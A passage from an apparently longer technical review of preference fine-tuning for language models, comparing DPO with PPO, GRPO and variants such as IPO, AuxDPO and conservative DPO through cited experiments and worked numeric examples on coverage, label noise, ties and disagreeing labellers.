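| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factuality | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

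PPO had an advantage in coding on every dataset, but its safety advantage came almost entirely from one, a collection of public votes from the website Chatbot Arena. Training on those votes cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on each of 14 full datasets. Its average score was 56.8 before preference training and ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 afterwards, with several datasets making it worse. A good dataset with DPO is therefore a better choice than a mediocre one with PPO.

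Unlike offline DPO, PPO can train on unlabelled prompts. Ivison and colleagues raised accuracy on GSM, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, from 46% to 62% by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the benchmark's training set. Adding unlabelled prompts is less dependable for general training. On a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, PPO with the large reward model averaged 65.8 and DPO 64.1. When the team added mathematics and coding prompts to PPO's training, its average dropped to 58.9, below the model's score before preference training.

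### The same loss with different answers

PPO and DPO differ in several ways. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) isolated one of them, which is that PPO keeps generating new answers during training.

The experiments used one loss throughout, a close relative of DPO's called identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses a squared error to push the difference between the two outputs' log-ratios towards a fixed target. In the offline version, the policy trained on a fixed set of pairs. In the online version, the policy generated two new answers at each step, and a preference model picked the winner. This preference model was trained on the same fixed pairs, so neither version had access to extra judgements. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" model, standing in for human raters, supplied the original labels and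 judged the final results. Most of the policies had 770 million parameters.

Online training generally won more comparisons at the same KL divergence, and it reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The lead was largest for summarisation and for helpfulness in dialogue. With both methods, quality rose and then fell as training continued, the usual pattern of overoptimisation. The online version used a single group of settings, whereas the offline results pooled a search over many, so if anything the design favoured offline training. However, the policies were small even for 2024, and online training requires more compute at the same KL divergence.

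The result is odd because the new answers include no new human judgements. The preference model learned only from the fixed pairs, and the offline policy was trained on the same pairs. There are several explanations for what the new answers add.

### Gaps in the data

One candidate is coverage. The three-answer example in the previous section showed that comparisons of A with B leave the probability of C undetermined. Xu and colleagues give a starker case. Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three answers, and the dataset contains one pair, in which the first answer beats the second. If the policy gives these two answers probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is

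$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever b, the probability of the second answer, is zero, so a policy that gives the three answers probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises it. PPO would never produce that policy, because the KL penalty becomes infinite if a policy gives any probability to an answer that has zero probability under the reference model.

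Real language models give every possible answer some probability, but a milder form of the problem still occurs. In a toy experiment with eight prompts and eight possible answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also overrated missing answers, but the KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this into a theorem. Suppose that the answers in the dataset come from the reference model. Their strong condition, global coverage, requires a constant C such that, for every possible policy π,

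$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

"Every possible policy" includes one that always gives the answer with the lowest probability under the reference model. For that policy, the ratio is 1 divided by that probability. There are about 10<sup>470</sup> texts of 100 tokens, so the least likely has a probability of at most 10<sup>−470</sup>, and C must be at least 10<sup>470</sup>. A language model can formally satisfy the condition, but a constant that large makes the guarantee worthless.

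Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee that it reaches the optimal policy. Online RLHF needs coverage only of policies within some KL distance of the reference model, and it can keep the policy within that distance because it measures the divergence on the policy's own samples. Offline DPO doesn't sample from its policy, and when coverage is incomplete, that policy can have infinite KL divergence from the reference model.

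Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) keeps DPO's loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty calculated on answers that the policy generates during training. These answers need no labels, so HyPO still needs no reward model. It beat DPO on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 and at summarising Reddit posts, where it had a higher win rate and lower KL divergence. DPO's disadvantage therefore seems to come partly from the lack of a KL penalty measured on the policy's own answers.

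A theorem about guarantees describes the worst case. Tang and colleagues tested whether coverage explains the gap in practice. They saved every pair of answers from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them offline. The new policy was therefore trained on the same answers and labels as the online policy, in a different order. If the online run had succeeded because its answers covered a wider range, the new policy should have done equally well.

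It did barely better than ordinary offline training on most of the datasets. The exception was the Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to the online result. Shuffling the pairs thoroughly made the results worse, but shuffling them a little did not. The policy apparently benefits from seeing an answer at about the stage of training when it would write that answer itself.

I would not rely heavily on this for large models. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain imitation of the winning answers, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. With larger policies, the shuffled data also closed more of the gap on two of the three tasks, so coverage may explain more of it at the sizes developers use.

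Low-quality answers could also explain why offline training does worse, since an offline dataset often comes from a weaker model. Tang and colleagues tested this by generating a new dataset with the final, very successful policy from their online run and training the original model on it offline. These excellent answers were still far from what the original model could write, and training on them improved it only slightly.

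### Rare answers and easy checks

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that the value of fresh samples depends on how likely the reference model is to produce the best answers. If they are already likely, offline training works well, and simply imitating good answers may be enough. If they are rare, on-policy sampling helps because the policy can move towards them in stages, collecting new data at each stage.

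Tajwar and colleagues also separated the effect of on-policy sampling from the effect of explicitly training a model to make bad answers less likely. DPO and PPO both include this kind of training, but supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers doesn't. The two techniques brought separate benefits, so DPO stands to gain from adding on-policy sampling.

The comparisons with PPO gave mixed results, in the pattern that Tajwar and colleagues would predict. A fine-tuned model writes a decent Reddit summary most of the time, and on that task DPO and PPO performed similarly. Before preference training, Code Llama solved only 3.9% of the competition-level problems in APPS, even with five attempts at each, and PPO raised that figure to 9.1%. Other differences between these experiments could have produced the same pattern.

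*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) offers another explanation, that checking an answer is easier than generating one, as it is easier to learn to tell whether a limerick scans than to write one that does. On this view, a limited number of preference pairs can be enough to train a decent reward model, and reinforcement learning can then search for answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO has to learn to generate good answers directly from the same pairs. The advantage of reinforcement learning should therefore shrink on tasks where generating an answer is no harder than checking one.

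Some measurements by Tang and colleagues support this, since separate preference models learned more than offline policies of the same size did from the same data. The preference models classified between 70% and 90% of the training pairs correctly, while the policies, used as classifiers through their implicit rewards, peaked at about 70%.

Among the offline policies, those that were better classifiers did not write better answers. The online policies wrote the best answers, yet they classified the fixed pairs with slightly under 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. Improving the checker inside a DPO policy therefore seems to do little to improve its answers, whereas a checker that can label the policy's new answers does help.

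### Iterative and online DPO

Nothing in DPO's loss requires old data. A developer can supply new pairs as training goes on, in a loop:

1. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them. For mathematics or code, a program can check them against known solutions or tests.
3. A high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same prompt become a preference pair. If all the answers score the same, the developer skips the prompt.
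4. The policy trains on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.
5. The updated policy takes over the writing, and often becomes the new reference model too. The loop then returns to step 1.

In iterative DPO, the policy trains on the whole dataset before it writes new answers, and this loop may run only a few times. In online DPO, it writes new answers after every update. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats these as points on a scale set by s, the number of updates before the policy writes new answers. Online DPO has s = 1, offline DPO never writes new answers, and anything in between is "semi-online".

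The loop loses much of DPO's original simplicity because it again requires sampling and, unless the answers can be checked another way, a reward model. It still needs no value network. With s above 1, the machines that generate the answers can also process a whole interval's prompts in parallel without waiting for the next update.

Early results for the iterative version were mixed. Xu and colleagues tested it on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. Ordinary DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time when it started from a model trained on unrelated instructions. When they first fine-tuned that model on the dataset's safe answers, so that the model better matched the data, the figure rose to 71.8%. Iterative DPO from the same safer starting point reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, about the same as PPO's 99.5%.

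Iterative DPO didn't catch up with PPO on helpfulness. It finished at −2.96 and PPO at +1.69, on a scale where zero is the score of the dataset's official model. A model can be very safe by being unhelpful, so the safety figure alone overstates how well iterative DPO performs.

In the dialogue test, iterative DPO scored 0.678, closing about three-fifths of the gap between DPO's 0.611 and PPO's 0.718. But on the introductory APPS programming problems, it lowered Code Llama's success rate from 38.6% to 34.2%, even though the labels came from running the programs and were close to perfect.

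### Online DPO against GRPO

By 2025 PPO was no longer the obvious algorithm to compare with DPO, because many developers had moved to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO drops PPO's value network and instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt, then compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answers get an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

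Lanchantin and colleagues, who work mainly at Meta, compared GRPO with DPO at several refresh rates. Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers, and each pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect solution. For general chat, a reward model scored the answers, and the best and worst formed the pair. Mathematics results are the percentage of problems solved, and chat results are scores from GPT-4-class judges:

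| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO (s = 10) | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO (s = 1) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved roughly half of online DPO's improvement on each of the four benchmarks. Its training answers came from the starting model, so they were on-policy when training began and only became outdated as the policy changed. The offline and online versions had the same loss and the same source of labels, so the rest of the improvement came from refreshing the answers.

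The refreshes could be infrequent. On mathematics, a policy that generated new answers once every 100 updates scored 58.9 on Math500, as good as full online training. For chat, an interval of 100 updates made training too unstable, so the team used intervals of 5 and 10. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that a little shuffling does no harm.

Neither online DPO nor GRPO is clearly better. Their mathematics scores differ by less than a point, which is within the standard error on Math500. Online DPO scores about 8 points higher on AlpacaEval and about 4 points lower on Arena-Hard. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one, to use the whole group as GRPO does, and then adding GRPO's loss to DPO's. Neither change made a substantial difference. When both algorithms learn from newly generated answers scored the same way, the choice of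 loss seems to matter little, at least for this model.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and their chat results depend on automatic judges. The reward model tended to score long answers higher, so the chat models' answers grew longer during training. The researchers allowed for this when they chose which checkpoints to test, and both chat benchmarks are designed to correct for length, but some of the very large gains on AlpacaEval may still reflect the reward model's biases.

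Online DPO was also more troublesome to train than Rafailov and colleagues had promised. Runs often diverged suddenly until the team changed a setting in the optimiser. In the mathematics runs, answers could become much shorter if the reference model stayed fixed, and the policy's choice of tokens became much less varied. Variety also fell with GRPO, so that problem isn't specific to DPO.

Which skills improve also depends on the scorer. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered the model's Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and maths prompts together raised it to 57.3, and chat scores were slightly higher than with chat training alone.

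These results are hard to reconcile with the failure of iterative DPO on code. When the model couldn't solve a problem, Lanchantin and colleagues skipped it, whereas Xu and colleagues, who sampled five programs per problem, used a correct program from the dataset as the preferred answer. On hard problems, much of Xu and colleagues' supposedly newly sampled data would therefore have contained preferred answers that the model was unlikely to write. This may explain the different results. It is a guess, because the two projects also used different models and tasks, but it fits the other evidence on off-policy answers.

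### Can weak answers from other models do the job?

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) claims that a model can learn from the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair, even if both are poor and other models wrote them. If so, a developer could skip both the expensive model that writes excellent answers and the repeated sampling.

The test used the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. Its original preference data used high-quality preferred answers from strong models. In the replacement data, the preferred answers came from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and were paired with worse ones. After DPO on these weak pairs, the model scored an average of 0.4 points higher than the official Tülu 3 DPO model, which is effectively a tie, even though the original preferred answers were much better.

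A second result makes imitation an unlikely explanation. Training on preferred answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct raised Tülu's accuracy on the school mathematics benchmark by 5.5 points, although that Llama model is worse at the benchmark than Tülu was before the training. Copying a weaker model should not have this effect, but Tülu could have improved by learning which of two weak answers is better and moving further in that direction. DPO's loss allows for this because it doesn't depend on whether the preferred answer is good in itself.

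Ivison and colleagues had found something similar in 2024. In their tests on subsets of UltraFeedback, the best-performing dataset they tried, how annotators judged the answers seemed to matter more than the quality of the models that wrote them.

Tang and colleagues have the best evidence on the other side. They built datasets from policies at different stages of an online run to vary separately the contrast within a pair of answers and the pair's distance from the starting model. A larger contrast did not help when both answers came from policies that had moved far from the starting model, but taking at least one answer from the starting model did help. They suggest that a policy may fail to benefit from the contrast when the answers are too unlike its own.

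The two findings may be compatible. The policies that Tang and colleagues sampled had moved away from the starting model over hundreds or thousands of training steps. A small Qwen or Llama model writes ordinary assistant prose, which may be much closer to what Tülu would write. If so, the answers can come from another model as long as they resemble the policy's own.

However, the quality gap cannot be the whole explanation. In the mathematics experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, every pair set a correct solution against an incorrect one, which is about as clear a difference as a pair can have. Offline DPO still scored 5 points lower than online DPO on Math500. The Tülu result compares one offline dataset with another, so it shows that cheap pairs can replace expensive ones but doesn't measure the advantage of refreshing the pairs during training. A developer with no reward model and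 no automatic check can still improve a model substantially with weak pairs, but one who has either can expect to gain more by letting the model write new answers as it trains.

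## When does the equivalence with RLHF break down?

DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy if there is enough data, the policy can represent any distribution over outputs, and labellers choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. None of these conditions holds exactly in practice. Limited data and a policy that cannot represent every distribution can lead the two methods to different solutions. Departures from the Bradley–Terry model usually harm both methods, because RLHF fits its reward model under the same assumption.

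### When all the labels agree

In the earlier example of 100 labellers, training settled at an implicit reward difference of 1 because 27 labels disagreed with the other 73. If all 100 had agreed, no labels would have limited the difference. The loss on such a pair falls to 0.05 at a difference of 3 and to 0.00005 at a difference of 10, but it never reaches zero, so a larger difference always lowers it further.

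Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argued in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this makes β useless as a restraint on the policy. β determines how far the policy must move to reach a given margin, but here no finite margin minimises the loss. For any β, the loss approaches its minimum only as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero.

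Small samples often produce unanimous labels even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three randomly chosen labellers will all pick it about half the time. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair's labels are trivially unanimous.

To demonstrate the problem, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues took three possible answers and compared each pair once. A beat B and C, and B beat C. They trained a small policy on these comparisons for 18,000 steps at several values of β. DPO always ended up giving almost all the probability to A.

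In theory, RLHF has the same flaw, since an infinite reward gap fits unanimous labels best. In practice, developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the gap finite. With a gap of 3 and a β of 1, the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one are about 20 times as high under RLHF's optimal policy as under the reference model. The KL penalty prevents a larger shift. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks the protection that an underfitted one provides.

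A developer can still stop DPO early, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge. The weight on each pair also shrinks as its margin grows, so a short run at a low learning rate will end long before the policy becomes deterministic. One or two passes through 60,000 pairs is very different from 18,000 steps on three comparisons. But in a short run, the learning rate and the number of steps largely determine how far the policy moves from the reference model, which β was supposed to control.

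Their alternative is identity preference optimisation (IPO), the loss that Tang and colleagues used in their online and offline experiments. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that, under the Bradley–Terry model, both RLHF and DPO maximise an answer's average log-odds of beating other answers, minus the KL penalty. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). Going from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the log-odds as going from 50% to 91%, and certainty is worth infinitely much. IPO maximises the probability of winning instead, which can never exceed 1. The resulting loss is

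$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

The first two terms give the gap between the two outputs' log-ratios, and 1/(2β) is the target for that gap. In the training pair from earlier, the gap was 2 − (−5) = 7. With β = 0.1, IPO's target is 5, so IPO would narrow the gap, whereas DPO would keep widening it.

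β also regains its purpose. Suppose there are only two answers, equally likely under the reference model, and everyone prefers the first. DPO's optimum gives the first answer a probability of 1, whatever β is. IPO's optimum gives it 0.51 when β is 10, 0.62 when β is 1 and 0.99 when β is 0.1.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with a handful of answers. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) later tested both IPO and DPO on language models. In eight tests of how well trained models with 1 billion parameters or fewer distinguished better answers from worse ones, IPO beat DPO four times and lost four times. The argument for a finite target is sound, but using one doesn't reliably produce a better model.

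### When the policy cannot express the optimum

That paper is mainly about a different premise, that the trained network can represent the optimal policy. A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so it cannot represent the optimal policy for some reward functions.

Gopalan and colleagues worked out what DPO does with such a reward function. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of implicit reward functions that the policy can express. With unlimited Bradley–Terry labels, DPO finds the member of $\mathcal{R}$ that minimises

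$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\; \mathrm{KL}\big[P^*(i \text{ beats } j)\,\|\,P_r(i \text{ beats } j)\big]$$

Here $P^*$ is the true probability that people prefer response i to response j, $P_r$ is the probability implied by the candidate reward function r, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of times the dataset compares the two. DPO projects the true reward function onto the set of reward functions the policy can express, and the counts affect which one is closest. If the policy can express the true reward, every term can be zero at once, so the counts don't matter. Otherwise, DPO fits the frequently compared pairs at the expense of the rest.

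They give an example in which this makes the policy worse than it was before training. Three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and its probabilities for them are proportional to e<sup>θ</sup>, e<sup>−θ</sup> and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Increasing θ favours response 1 over response 3, but it also makes response 2, the best one, less likely.

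Up to a shared offset, the implicit rewards of responses 1, 2 and 3 are βθ, −βθ and 0. Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, whose true rewards differ by 1. DPO fits this difference by setting βθ to 1. The few comparisons that involve response 2 favour a negative θ, but they are too rare to have much effect.

The table shows the outcome for β = 1 and for other mixtures of comparisons. These figures are calculated from Gopalan and colleagues' example, but their paper does not report them.

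| Training | θ | Probability of the best response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons 1 v. 3 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.85 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons 1 v. 2 | −0.50 | 0.51 | 2.20 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons 2 v. 3 | −2.00 | 0.87 | 2.75 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally often | −0.43 | 0.48 | 2.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.00 | 0.66 | 2.42 |

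With the same policy, true rewards and loss, DPO can more than double the probability of the best response or cut it by almost three-quarters, depending on which comparisons dominate. When most comparisons are between responses 2 and 3, DPO achieves a higher reward than RLHF, but it moves so far from the reference model that it scores lower after the KL penalty is subtracted (2.09 against 2.15 for RLHF).

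RLHF moves θ in the right direction because it evaluates the responses that the policy produces, and the comparison counts do not affect the update once the reward is known. With an accurate reward, RLHF cannot lower the expected reward. The KL penalty is zero at the starting policy, so any policy that improves on the full objective must have a higher expected reward.

More data would not help DPO in this example, which already assumes unlimited labels and a perfect optimiser. Better coverage would not help either, because the reference model gives every response a probability of one-third and so satisfies the global coverage condition of Song and colleagues with C = 3. That condition therefore does not guarantee that DPO finds the best policy when the policy is limited.

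A policy with one parameter is an extreme case. A language model has billions of parameters and can usually raise the probability of one answer without halving that of a better one. The example proves that the failure is possible, but gives little indication of how large it would be in a real model. RLHF's advantage also depends on the reward model, which is a limited network too. Training it is the same kind of weighted projection, onto the rewards it can express. Its task is easier, though, because it only has to score text. Tang and colleagues found that separate preference models classified pairs better than policies of the same size, which suggests that this difference matters in practice.

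### AuxDPO, a proposed repair

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a modified loss that adds an adjustable number, δ, to the implicit reward of each output in the dataset. This lets the sum match rewards the policy alone could not represent.

If δ could take any value, it could explain all the labels by itself and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only adjustments that would not change the policy RLHF would choose, at least for small movements away from the reference model. In the three-response example, an adjustment qualifies if it is equal for responses 1 and 2. Subtracting the average from the true rewards of 2, 3 and 1 leaves 0, 1 and −1, which splits into two parts:

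- **The policy's part:** −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which the policy can express.
- **The adjustment:** 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which δ absorbs.

Working through the example again, we find that the policy then settles at θ = −0.5 when β is 1, however often each pair appears. θ moves in the right direction, but only half as far as in exact RLHF, because the method relies on an approximation that is accurate only when β is large.

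In a real model, AuxDPO enforces the restriction through a penalty calculated from the reference model's gradients on the training outputs. The extra variables add little computation, since there are only two per preference pair. However, a dataset usually contains far fewer outputs than the model has parameters, so few or no adjustments may satisfy the restriction exactly. The outcome could then depend on how heavily the developer weights the penalty.

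Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and reported that its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained on part of the benchmark, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO also beat DPO in all 12 tests of telling better answers from worse ones, across three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

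A gain of 14 points on exam questions is surprisingly large for training on general chat preferences. Gopalan and colleagues didn't include RLHF in these comparisons, so they haven't shown that AuxDPO reaches the solution it was designed to approximate. The better scores also don't prove that AuxDPO works by correcting the projection, since the extra variables could help in other ways, such as absorbing noisy labels.

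### Wrong labels

The third premise is that labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model. The equivalence often holds even when they don't. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that DPO and RLHF still have the same optimal policy if some reward function fits the labels best. (None does when the labels are unanimous, because a wider gap between the two outputs' rewards always fits better.) If the policy is flexible enough, both methods therefore learn the same errors from the labels.

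The Bradley–Terry model already allows for some inconsistency, since it predicts split votes when two answers are similar in quality. But labellers can also click the wrong button, which is as likely on an easy pair as on a hard one. If 10% of labels are reversed at random, a reward gap of 5 that should produce 99% agreement will produce only 89%, which corresponds to a gap of 2.1.

Plain DPO is also sensitive to individual labelling errors. It gives the most weight to pairs that the policy orders incorrectly, and once the policy has learned the general pattern, a mislabelled pair counts as one of these.

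Conservative DPO is a variant that assumes a fraction ε of the labels are wrong and trains on both possibilities. With m as the margin, the loss for one pair is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) \;-\; \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

The second term grows as the margin widens, so the loss is lowest at a finite margin, log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 when ε is 0.1. Conservative DPO therefore also solves the problem of unanimous labels, and β again limits how far the policy moves.

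Label smoothing subtracts ε from each pair's weight in the gradient, which only partly reduces the influence of wrong labels. With ε = 0.1, a wrongly labelled pair at a margin of −3 still has a weight of 0.85, down from 0.95. The developer also has to guess ε, and too high a guess limits how much the policy learns from correctly labelled pairs. Label smoothing works for an RLHF reward model too, since it has the same loss and the same wrong labels.

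### Ties

Sometimes neither answer is better, and the Bradley–Terry model can't represent such ties. It can give each answer a 50% chance of winning, but one of them must win.

Developers commonly discard tied pairs. The Llama 3 and Qwen2 teams both selected pairs with a clear difference for DPO, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of keeping the ties. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two closest in score formed a tied pair, with the higher-scoring one counted as the winner. They also tested summarisation, using a DPO model to identify the ties.

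Adding tied pairs to the training data for plain DPO made translations and summaries worse at nearly every level of KL divergence. It also kept the policy closer to the reference model, because when people are equally likely to choose either answer, the best policy gives the two answers the same probability ratio as the reference model does.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the Bradley–Terry model with two statistical models from 1967 and 1970 that give ties a probability of their own. In the older one, by Rao and Kupper, an answer wins outright only if its advantage exceeds a threshold:

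$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2 - \alpha)$$

The remaining probability goes to a tie. Chen and colleagues set α to log 3, so two equally good answers tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. Training still widens the margin for pairs with a clear preference, but pushes it towards zero for tied pairs.

With either model, adding ties did not cause the loss of quality seen in plain DPO, and the policy again stayed closer to the reference model. The benefit is modest, because a developer who discards ties gets good results with plain DPO. The extended models mainly make use of data that would otherwise be discarded. An RLHF reward model needs the same extension to learn from ties.

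### Preferences that no single score can represent

People might prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward function can reproduce this cycle, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If the three preferences are equally strong, the best-fitting reward function gives all three answers the same score.

Preferences can violate the Bradley-Terry model without forming a cycle. Suppose that 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. Under the model, each figure implies a reward difference of 1, so A's reward should be 2 higher than C's and 88% of people should prefer A to C. If only 73% do, the majority preferences still follow the order A, B, C, but no set of rewards fits all three percentages.

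In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how far preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model. They add up the log-odds around a triangle of answers (A against B, B against C, and C against A). Under the model, the sum is zero. In the example without a cycle, it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and in a cycle of three 73% preferences it is 3. Their measure, triangle-curl, is the average of the squared sum over random triples of answers. It is zero exactly when the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model.

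Their bound on how far DPO's loss stays above the best possible value has one part that depends on the limits of the network and another that depends on triangle-curl. A larger network can make the first part arbitrarily small but doesn't affect the second. Gopalan and colleagues found a separate problem, in which the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model but the policy is too limited.

The analysis covers predicting choices but not writing good answers. Wills and colleagues point out that a policy can make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other while making both less likely. RLHF doesn't avoid the problem, because its reward model also gives each answer a single score.

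### People who disagree

Labels pooled from different people can violate the Bradley–Terry model even when each person follows it perfectly. DPO fits a single reward function to all the labels, but *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that generally no single reward function explains the combined choices of people whose reward functions differ.

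With enough data and a flexible policy, DPO's implicit rewards rank answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative from the dataset. This happens because DPO's best fit matches each answer's average win rate, and a higher predicted win rate requires a higher implicit reward.

This also casts doubt on one of the toy examples in the IPO paper. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that, with four answers and some intransitive preferences, DPO chose the first answer even though the fourth beat each of the others 75% of the time. If all pairs are equally common, the fourth answer has an average win rate of 0.69 (counting a comparison with itself as half a win) and the first has 0.50, so DPO's exact optimum should also favour the fourth. The reported result may be due to which pairs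 were sampled, or to incomplete training.

A Borda count depends on the competition. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people and three answers:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

If answer 3 makes up 2% of the sampled answers and the other two are equally common, DPO favours answer 2, which has the highest average. If answer 3 makes up 4%, DPO favours answer 1. Nobody's preferences have changed, and the reversal would occur even with infinite data.

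They also looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, estimating rewards for groups of respondents from their answers. In 306 questions, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking, and in 136 it could change the top choice. Most rankings were stable, but a survey question has far fewer options than a chatbot has possible answers.

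In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one-third of people strongly want long summaries, one-third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but DPO ranks medium ones first, an effect the researchers call the promotion of mediocrity.

That judgement is disputable. In a vote between the medium summary and either alternative, two of the three groups lean towards medium, and many people would consider it a fair compromise. Its lead is also tiny. It wins 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so DPO would hardly change the probabilities. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that whether a developer should maximise average reward at all is a question about fairness.

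A developer who does want the highest average reward cannot tell from anonymous labels which answer has it. Suppose 60% of labels favour answer A over B. Everyone might slightly prefer A, with a reward difference of 0.4. Or 70% of people might prefer A by 1.8 while the other 30% prefer B by 10. The second population would produce the same 60%, but B would have the higher average reward. With one label per person, the developer cannot distinguish the two cases, and this limits RLHF as much as DPO.

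*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, measures how much this could reduce average satisfaction in the worst case. Each person rates each answer between 0 and 1, and chooses between two answers with a Bradley–Terry probability based on k times the difference in their ratings. (The paper writes k as β, which is unrelated to DPO's β.) A method's distortion is the best achievable average rating divided by the average rating the method achieves. If each person supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about k/2. For k = 10, the average rating could therefore be about a fifth of the best achievable.

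RLHF and DPO are equivalent in this analysis. Their worst-case distortion is at least about k when nothing ties the policy to a reference model, and it can grow exponentially in k when KL divergence from the reference model is limited. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a vote, keeps the distortion at about k/2 in both settings.

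These figures are for the worst possible population, and Gölz and colleagues don't claim that real users resemble it. But the figures do show that choosing RLHF over DPO doesn't protect against disagreement. A better safeguard would be a different objective, such as Nash learning, or more information about who gave each label.

Even if the dataset records only which two labels came from the same person, Shirali and colleagues can estimate how much people disagree about a pair and add an approximate correction to DPO's loss. If every type of person labels every pair, DPO can learn the policy with the highest average reward, but only by training on the pairs where all types agree. They prove that, with more than three types, no loss of this kind can use the other pairs and still guarantee reaching that policy.

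They tested the second approach on Llama-3-8B, using chatbot conversations relabelled for three imaginary types of user who preferred long, short and medium-length text. DPO's implicit rewards ranked 67.4% of test pairs the same way as the average reward when each label came from a random type, and 71.7% when all the types had agreed on it. A separate reward model scored 89.6% and 93.9% on the same two datasets. In this experiment, training a reward model improved accuracy far more than resolving the disagreement did.

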